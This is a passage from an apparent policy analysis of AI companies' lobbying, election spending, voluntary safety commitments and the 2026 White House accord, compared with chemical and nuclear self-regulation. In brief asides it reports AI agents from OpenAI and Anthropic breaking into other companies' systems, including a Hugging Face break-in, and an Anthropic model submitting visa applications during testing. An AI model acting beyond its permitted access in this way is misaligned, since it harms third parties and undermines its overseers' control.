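The second column allows for a weak law because a company may forestall a stricter law by supporting a weak one instead of making a promise. Such a company can also be expected to resist amendments that strengthen the weak law.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois look more like the result of forestalling than of capture. Each company writes most of its own framework, which fits forestalling. The main duties exempt startups, and large developers pay part of the cost of New York's new office, neither of which fits capture well. However, legislators who were worried about harming startups, or unsure what a good standard would be, might have chosen the same design without any pressure from companies.

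The trade groups that complained about SB 53's exemption for small developers were asking for wider coverage, as one would expect under regulatory capture. But they opposed the bill, so they may also have complained in order to defeat it. Their request would be better evidence of capture if they had offered to support the bill in return.

The motives behind voluntary measures are also hard to infer. Innes and Sam (2008) list reasons a firm might cut pollution voluntarily, including to deter lobbying for stricter standards, to encourage stricter standards that hurt rivals, to avoid future liability and to get fewer inspections. A company that publishes a safety framework could have any of these motives, or it could want a safer product.

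### OpenAI's state-by-state strategy

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has been unusually open about trying to shape the law. In the spring of 2026, with Congress deadlocked, he described a plan he called "reverse federalism", according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. OpenAI would persuade a "critical mass" of large states to pass matching laws that together would act as a national standard. The company counted California and New York as successes and had just endorsed the Illinois bill.

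Lehane said these states were going to regulate AI whatever OpenAI did, so the only question was what kind of rules they would choose. A company that believes this has little reason to keep fighting a law but good reason to shape it. The plan also explains why OpenAI could go from opposing SB 1047 to endorsing state laws without becoming much more willing to accept liability.

Lehane's model was the technology industry's approach to data privacy law. While Congress failed to pass a national privacy law, the industry's lobbyists persuaded many states to adopt nearly identical ones. Privacy advocates thought those laws favored the industry, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, because government oversight would give the public more confidence in AI. Politico described the laws he favored as more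 permissive than safety advocates wanted, with little new liability for catastrophic harm.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken both California bills and had pressed Hochul to bring New York's law closer to California's. Calvin is an opponent of OpenAI, which subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53, but his account of the company's aims largely agrees with Lehane's.

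How much OpenAI achieved is less clear. Lehane credited its success to working with governors, who he said were sensitive to the risk of losing AI business. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, denied that any one group had designed the governor's decisions. Lehane had reason to exaggerate OpenAI's influence, and Newsom's office had reason to play it down. California gave OpenAI only a small part of what it asked for in August 2025, and SB 53 resembles Anthropic's July 2024 proposal more than anything in OpenAI's letters. New York's final law fits Lehane's account better because it copies most of California's definitions, though Hochul may have wanted consistent rules for her own reasons.

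Illinois is the best test of this charge. If OpenAI were using weak laws to keep out strict ones, it should have asked Illinois to copy California's law and leave out the audits. Calvin said he would have predicted that, and was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed the bill with the audits. He thought OpenAI might have made a "deliberate reset" after realizing that its earlier approach wasn't working. OpenAI may still have accepted audits in the hope of avoiding something it disliked more, such as liability, but the theory is harder to test if it also covers support for stricter laws.

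### Anthropic's leaked federal bill

Anthropic had a better record of supporting safety laws than OpenAI, but it faced similar accusations in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the federal government block a model's release or use, but only in narrow circumstances. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and had to involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

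Only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and only by petitioning a federal court and proving its case. Independent evaluators would have registered with the department and checked developers' models. A developer could have paid its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and the evaluator would have had to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

The draft would also have preempted some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry". Critics compared it unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer, an AI policy publication, that Anthropic's draft was weaker because it set no standards or licensing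 for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and because it made a dangerous model much harder to block.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, said that without a license requirement, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. The rule against paying for a particular result doesn't fully solve this, since a developer could still choose a lenient evaluator and rehire it the next year. A license or a minimum standard would limit how lenient an evaluator could be.

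The requirement to go to court is easier to defend. Blocking a model could cost its developer billions of dollars, and a hostile administration could abuse the power to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this because it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labeled a supply-chain risk. But an imminent disaster may leave no time for a court case, and evidence that it is imminent could easily arrive too late. A better rule might let officials suspend a model for a few days while a judge considers the evidence.

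Anthropic told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. That promise answered one complaint, but Stanciuc reports no similar promise to license evaluators or make models easier to block. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, which isn't necessarily inconsistent with the preemption in its draft. The ban would have removed state rules without adding federal safety rules, while the draft would have replaced them with federal provisions, including a power to block models that none of the three state laws provides.

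Promoting a weaker bill while a stronger one is before Congress looks like an attempt to head off the stronger one. It could also be an attempt to write a bill that a divided Congress would pass. Anthropic's reaction to the FRONTIER Act would help show which it is, because a company that wanted the strongest bill that could pass would accept the stricter terms once they had enough votes.

### Lobbying in Washington

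AI companies now spend heavily on federal lobbying, though most of the reported totals include lobbying on much more than safety laws. Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, found that eight technology companies spent $71 million on lobbying in 2025. Meta spent $26.29 million and OpenAI just under $3 million, according to Particle.news's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. The eight include Snap and ByteDance, which owned TikTok, so some of the money probably went to lobbying on social media issues.

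Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI at least once that year, about 26% of all federal lobbyists, compared with 11% a few years earlier. Many of them must have worked for companies that use AI but don't develop it, and they could as easily have lobbied on chips or copyright as on catastrophic risk.

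Frontier developers that make little besides AI spend less on lobbying than Meta but are catching up. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). Meta spent $7.1 million in the same quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined record of $3.17 million in the second quarter (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). In the third quarter, Meta spent $5.9 million, again the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

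These figures show how much each company spends on access, but not what it asks for. Anthropic, which had supported more binding safety rules than OpenAI, also spent more on lobbying. Using lobbying spending to measure resistance to regulation would therefore wrongly rank Anthropic as more resistant than OpenAI.

### Election money and the 2026 midterms

Election spending is easier to interpret because the main groups state their goals. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't coordinate their spending with candidates. The first big AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It favors light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws.

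The network's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna (Gage, *The AI Factions*, 2026). The network said it had raised more than $140 million by April 2026 (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). The Brockmans gave their own money, so the donation doesn't prove that OpenAI shared all of the network's goals. But it is awkward for OpenAI that its president helped fund a campaign against the co-author of a state safety law while Lehane was presenting that law as a success.

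Meta set up its own committees. The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* listed American Tech Excellence, with $45 million, and META California, with $20 million, but counted both as dormant in June. Other Meta committees were active in Texas and Illinois. Politico reported that super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races. Meta therefore had far more money available than the tracker had recorded it spending, and a large unspent fund can influence legislators who fear it will be used against them.

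Anthropic funded the other side, giving $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to a network of super PACs that favor stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go toward elections. That restriction may have had little effect on total election spending, because a nonprofit that receives money for policy work can spend more of its other donations on elections. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the Public First super PACs.

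By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the midterms. More of the direct spending on candidates came from groups favoring more regulation, which spent $44.4 million, than from those favoring light regulation, which spent $27.9 million. The $44.4 million isn't all company money, because it includes spending by groups funded by technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

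The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) included other pro-safety groups and put the total at $27 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two companies he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

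Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but not clearly a friendlier member of Congress. The defeat might still have discouraged other legislators from sponsoring safety bills. The cryptocurrency industry used its super PACs this way in 2024, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, points out that the strategy depends on lawmakers fearing the PACs.

The November results probably made lawmakers less afraid.

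| Network | Position on regulation | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost all three competitive races that it entered; its wins came mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Stronger regulation of AI | All 10 candidates that one or both opposed lost |

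Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The winners Public First supported included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who ran for the House of Representatives.

AI money deserves neither credit nor blame for most of these results. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so almost any group that supported Republicans in close races did badly. Win rates can also exaggerate a group's influence. White describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which industry groups give small sums to candidates who are nearly certain to win, partly to make their own record look better. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) called it unclear how strongly AI had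 affected the congressional results, even though 56% of voters in one poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Leading the Future's spending had also not achieved the group's main goal, as Congress still hadn't passed a law preempting state AI rules. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent and says it will continue through 2028.

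### The case for letting companies lobby

Lobbying is lawful, and the U.S. Constitution protects the right to petition the government. Companies that have to follow a law should be able to tell legislators how it would affect them. Legislators also need their advice. California's Assembly staff had to use leaked specifications of GPT-4 when they analyzed SB 1047, and in its letter on that bill, Anthropic pointed out practical problems that people who had never trained a large model could easily miss.

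This defense is much stronger for letters and meetings than for election money, since an advertisement against Bores did not help legislators learn how to test a model. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. It argued that political spending on this scale gives a few people influence that almost no other American can afford. That objection applies to Anthropic's money as well as Brockman's, and it would hold even if every donor sincerely wanted good policy.

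Companies can fairly reply that spending doesn't reveal a motive. A developer that thinks a bill is dangerous might hire the same lobbyists as one that merely thinks it is expensive. Knowing what the lobbyists ask for would help to tell the two apart, but federal lobbying reports list bills and issues without requiring companies to state their positions. The public learned the terms of Anthropic's draft only because someone leaked it. If companies had to publish the legislative text they give to lawmakers, outsiders could compare it with the companies' public promises before a law passed.

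## Whether self-regulation can work without legal penalties

Even if the critics are right about companies' motives, voluntary commitments could work if something other than a fine makes companies keep them. Defenders think reputation, employees and ordinary law often do this well enough, but critics think too much money is at stake for these pressures to work.

### The case for promises before laws

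Voluntary commitments usually come sooner than laws. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and twelve had done so by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The first state law requiring a framework took effect in January 2026, more than two years after Anthropic wrote one.

Promises are also easier to correct than laws. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, made the case for soft law in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Soft law means standards, codes and promises that set expectations but no government can enforce directly. Marchant argued that AI changes much faster than legislatures and agencies can write rules. Companies and standards bodies can adopt soft law quickly, revise it when they learn something, try several approaches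 at once and apply the same one in many countries.

Rules that turn out badly can be hard to remove. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford gives the example of America's National Environmental Policy Act. Full reviews under the act sometimes take more than four or five years, and have delayed clean-energy projects. He thinks trying a safety practice voluntarily first gives legislators evidence that it will work and won't backfire.

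SB 53 is a good example of this sequence, since it legally requires companies to publish a document they were already publishing. Wildeford's own example is aviation, where he says airlines' voluntary standards later became the foundation for federal rules. But Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when American passenger airlines barely existed, and much of the industry wanted the law because people were afraid to fly. Aviation is therefore better evidence that voluntary standards can improve a law than that lawmakers should wait decades to pass one.

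### What a broken promise costs

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, written just after the 2024 Seoul summit, argued that companies could violate their safety frameworks "without serious repercussions". It said that the pressure to make a profit would weaken even sincere promises, and that only binding rules could withstand it.

A reader familiar with voluntary commitments in other industries commented that a company that abandons a promise looks untrustworthy to the public, regulators and its own staff. The company may also be liable for deceptive advertising if it used the promise to sell a product, or for misleading shareholders if it is publicly traded. Large companies also build teams and procedures around a promise, and these are harder to dismantle than to create.

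Breaking a voluntary promise can lead to large legal penalties. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, even if no law required the promise they broke. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and they settled in 2012 with an order restricting the company's conduct. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. This was 5,000 times the maximum fine for a first violation of SB 53, but it came seven years after the order.

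Shareholders can sue too, but they need a statement specific enough to be false. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had defrauded investors when its chief executive broke the company's ethics code, because it considered the code aspirational. Massey Energy had told investors that safety was its priority and cited its accident rates before an explosion at one of its coal mines killed 29 people in 2010. A court let the investors' lawsuit go ahead, and it ended in a $265 million settlement. A court would probably treat an AI company's promise of "robust" safeguards like Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, but a claim that the company ran a particular test before release is closer to what Massey told investors.

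Promises can also affect negligence cases. Wildeford points out that courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do. If most frontier developers keep a promise to test for biological risks, a developer that skips the test will find it harder to defend itself after an accident, even if it never made the promise.

All of these legal threats mostly punish a company for saying one thing and doing another, so a company can escape them by openly changing its promise. Anthropic did this in February 2026 when it dropped its general promise to pause. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which, after employee protests, promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, then removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. He allows that the change may have been justified, but consumer-protection law could do nothing about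 it either way.

### Whether a board or employees can resist the pressure

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley took part in OpenAI's self-governance as members of the nonprofit board that controlled the company. The board had the legal power to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board.

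Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI board members, argued in The Economist in May 2024 that companies can't reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit and that governments have to regulate them. OpenAI's example is difficult for defenders of self-regulation because the company's structure was designed to withstand this pressure. It also casts doubt on the idea that employees will enforce a company's promises. Employees may resign over a broken safety promise, as some did in 2026, but many also own shares in the company, and nearly all of them sided against the board when it fired Sam Altman in 2023.

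The episode is weaker evidence about safety promises in particular. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. So the board that investors and employees defeated was trying to control its chief executive rather than enforce a safety framework. Toner and McCauley were also on the losing side of the dispute.

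Wildeford agrees with much of the critics' case. He expects competition to push companies into cutting corners, and he worries that AI may not allow people to learn from disasters in the usual way. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse killed 78 people in the town of Austin in 1911, but a large enough AI disaster might leave nobody alive to pass a law. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good start and that governments should be ready to go further, which is fairly close to the Center for AI Safety's position. They differ on how much a promise is worth in the meantime, which other industries have tested.

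### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's reputation collapsed, and in the late 1980s its main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a program called Responsible Care that every member had to adopt. Its codes of good practice covered matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and talking to local communities. Members reported on their own progress, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel companies that ignored the codes, but it had not done so by the time researchers studied the program.

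In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether self-regulation worked in the chemical industry. They followed about 3,600 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Federal law already required these facilities to report their toxic releases. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much pollution to expect from each facility, given its size and part of the industry. They counted a facility as relatively clean if it released less than expected.

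Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the program. Members' facilities then improved more slowly than nonmembers'. The whole industry was getting cleaner, so a member could truthfully advertise lower emissions even though the program had probably not caused them.

This design can't fully rule out other explanations. Members were larger and better known, and they may have made their cheapest improvements before the program began. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found a similar result using data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method was intended to separate the program's effect from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. Membership may have protected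 companies from criticism and so reduced the pressure on them to improve.

In a companion paper, the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at a member's plant by roughly 70%, a much better result than they found for pollution. The difference makes sense if companies follow through mainly when failure would harm them. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

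If AI companies behave similarly, they should keep some promises much better than others. A developer loses a lot if someone steals its model weights or its own agents damage its computers, so it has good reason to keep its security promises. But it would bear only a small part of the harm if its model helped a terrorist make a biological weapon, so outside enforcement matters more for its promises about that risk, although the public may also care more about them.

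The chemical association eventually gave up relying on members' own reports. In 2002 it decided to require outside certification.

### INPO and the nuclear industry

American nuclear companies built a much stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company operating a nuclear plant joined. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the companies' position. Another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so even the best operator's business depended on the worst operator running its plants competently.

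INPO sent teams of around twenty people, many of them borrowed from other plants, to inspect each plant for about two weeks, watching people work as well as reading paperwork. INPO then gave the plant a rating and discussed it with the company's chief executive. It kept the reports from the public so that employees would speak frankly, but chief executives learned at private meetings how their plants compared with everyone else's. Rees found that embarrassment in front of their peers strongly motivated executives to improve.

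By the industry's count, emergency shutdowns fell from more than seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and owners had their own reason to prevent shutdowns, since a plant that keeps shutting down loses money.

Peer pressure had limits. INPO had criticized the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a harsh assessment for the owner's board of directors, and the company's president and chairman soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's authority depended partly on the NRC, because a company that ignored INPO had to worry about a regulator that could close its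 plant.

Nuclear companies also face pressure from their jointly owned insurer, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry about $1 billion in property insurance, so a company that INPO expelled could lose its coverage and, unless it found a replacement, be unable to operate its plants legally. Although INPO writes no laws and imposes no fines, its system is still backed by legal penalties.

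Even so, the courts have not let INPO replace binding rules altogether. Congress told the NRC in 1983 to issue requirements for training nuclear workers. The NRC instead issued a policy statement that relied on INPO's accreditation of training programs. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that a nonbinding statement was not enough, and the NRC adopted a binding rule in 1993. INPO continued to accredit the programs, which preserved the industry's expertise, but the NRC could now enforce the training requirements.

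### When companies follow through

Chemicals and nuclear power differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which feature made the difference. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a single program across many industries. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered to reduce penalties for companies that looked for, reported and fixed their own violations. Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act to see when a promise to self-regulate in this way led to better compliance.

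Facilities were more likely to follow through on their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because people believe more in practices they choose freely. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can usefully add to conventional enforcement but can't replace it.

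The finding about threats gives defenders of self-regulation some support, because a government that forces a reluctant company to sign a promise may get little change in its behavior. But close inspection is different from an explicit threat, and the best results came from a regulator that inspected every company and let companies volunteer.

These facilities promised to police themselves under a law that already bound them, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when a company promises something that no law requires, as the first AI companies did in 2023. The results may apply better to frontier developers now that three American states and the EU have laws, but the American laws provide for little or no routine inspection by regulators.

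### Which of these conditions AI has

Self-regulation is easier in an industry with few companies. Suppose a safety practice costs a company $10 million a year and prevents $90 million in expected damage to the industry's reputation, spread evenly across every company. With six companies, each saves itself $15 million by following the practice, so doing so is profitable even if no other company follows it. With 150 companies, each saves itself only $600,000 and has good reason to leave the practice to others. The numbers are invented, but the example helps explain why a handful of frontier developers might regulate themselves better than the chemical industry did.

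Now suppose that skipping the practice also lets a company release sooner and take $20 million in profit from its rivals. Following it then costs $30 million in all, twice the $15 million it saves the company. Self-regulation would need a penalty of more than $15 million, such as higher insurance premiums or lost customers, to make the practice worthwhile again.

INPO mostly avoided this problem because its members hardly competed. Most American electricity companies were local monopolies in the 1980s, and state regulators often let them pass their costs on to customers. The companies could share safety lessons without helping a rival. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, employees and investors, and would hesitate to let a competitor's engineers spend two weeks watching them work.

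| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Leading AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 100 | More than 50 | Six signed the White House accord |
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong after Three Mile Island | Fairly strong |
| Competition between members | Considerable | Little | Intense |
| Inspection | Members reported on themselves | Regular visits by an industry body | Each company has promised to hire its own auditor |
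| Expulsion | Possible but unused | Could cost a company its insurance | No announced procedure |
| Regulator in the background | EPA, with public data on emissions | NRC, which can close a plant | State attorneys general and the EU's AI Office |

AI companies share a reputation to some extent. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society. OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. If people blame the whole industry for such incidents, every developer has an interest in its rivals' safety. But customers can leave a company that has an accident for one that hasn't, which customers of nuclear power companies could rarely do.

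An AI industry group would have difficulty punishing a company by expelling it, because a company can sell AI models without belonging to any group. Competitors that agreed to cut off another company might also face an antitrust lawsuit. Large customers and insurers could impose a similar penalty by refusing to deal with developers that fail an inspection, as the nuclear insurer did.

The European AI Office is the closest thing frontier developers have to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because it can examine models and ask for their withdrawal. American states can seek only small fines, and none of their laws requires a license that a developer could lose. The AI industry has few companies, and they partly share a reputation, but so far it lacks most of what made the judgments of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations hard for nuclear plant operators to ignore.

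### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a lunch at the White House. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House also calls the agreement an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

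*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg was the accord's main author. He discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, then circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments, so the accord covers fewer of the large developers than those commitments did.

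Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text. Each company promises to do four things:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they don't hack into systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
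- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

The accord's four steps are sensible and resemble how companies check their financial accounts. The outside assessment is the main improvement on the 2023 and 2024 commitments. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the steps set no point at which a company must stop. A company could find a serious danger, report it to its board and continue training while it looked for a solution.

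Trump called the accord "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies would police each other and that their businesses were at stake if something went wrong, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Johnson described the commitments as voluntary at the same event. In practice, then, "morally binding" means the accord has no penalties of its own and relies on reputation and any other laws that apply.

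The companies have few ways to police each other. INPO's members let staff from rival plants inspect them and saw how their ratings compared. Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. Anthropic would have no obvious way to learn that Meta's controls had failed unless Meta or its auditor disclosed it.

Other laws could still give the accord some force. If a company copies its accord controls into the safety framework that California requires, the state can fine it for not following them. The FTC could treat a false claim of compliance with the accord as deceptive, though Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball also points to a growing risk from lawsuits. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging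 Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Those risks would exist without the accord, though auditors' reports could give plaintiffs more evidence.

The accord allows for later legislation, according to the Free Press Journal, and Zuckerberg told reporters that it was only a start. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. According to Duball, however, Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse, which made the accord a stopgap.

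The voluntary accord can easily be read as an attempt to forestall legislation, since a company that had refused to sign Europe's code of practice wrote it just as public concern was rising, and a president who opposed legislation signed it. But as with the 2023 commitments, the public lost little if Congress wasn't going to act anyway, and the accord might get auditors into companies sooner. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Juan Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

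### What has happened since the signing

The government acted first. On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The chairman's role partly makes up for Trump's earlier omission, because the FTC can investigate deceptive promises. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported on October 13 that the task force had taken its first "action" after one of Anthropic's models submitted visa applications during testing.

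Two days later the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). A temporary task force can draw attention to a broken promise, but it is a poor substitute for the NRC, which had permanent inspectors and could close a plant.

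In November, two people at auditing firms complained that the accord set no rules for auditors. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argued that a credible market would protect the public and protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less. Both writers' firms would probably gain business from stricter rules, but the problem is real. If six companies choose their own auditors with no common standard, their reports could be impossible to compare.

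The companies finally set dates when they met the task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has replaced xAI among the signatories.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
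| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

If the companies meet the first deadline, they will have auditors a full year before Illinois's audit duty begins. Defenders of voluntary commitments cite this kind of speed as an advantage. The dates also make the promise easier to enforce indirectly. A listed company that lied about having hired an auditor could face the kind of lawsuit that Massey did, because that is a question of fact, whereas whether its controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion.

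The other milestones are less firm. The companies set their own minimum standards, and the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting by the end of January. The list does not require them to publish the auditors' findings, and it sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline before any outside assessment is complete.

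## Whether companies do what they say

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said the bill would formalize what it and several rivals already did. If the whole industry already does these things, a law like SB 53 mostly adds the burden of being checked, and an honest company could reasonably think it unnecessary. But if companies often fail to do what they promised, the law would force them to change, which would help explain some of their opposition.

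Researchers have mostly tested whether companies do what they say by reading what the companies publish, which is better evidence of what they document than of what they do internally. A few disputed releases, a lawsuit and a resignation give a closer view, mainly of OpenAI.

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. Two researchers separately gave each company a yes or a no on 30 indicators, using only what the company had published by December 31, 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

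The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety. The other ten companies averaged 41%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed just five months before the cutoff.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none showed all three practices Wang and colleagues looked for. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 67%.) Companies did much better when a promise also helped them sell something. For example, all 16 described what their models could do.

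A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence of a practice, though the company may still have followed it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their models, and a company with excellent security might keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories mostly use models that other companies built, so they have few weights of their own to protect.

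The 53% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate. If every yes is correct, companies were keeping between 53% and 100% of their promises, as the indicators define them. If they were also doing half of what they hadn't documented, the figure would be about 77%.

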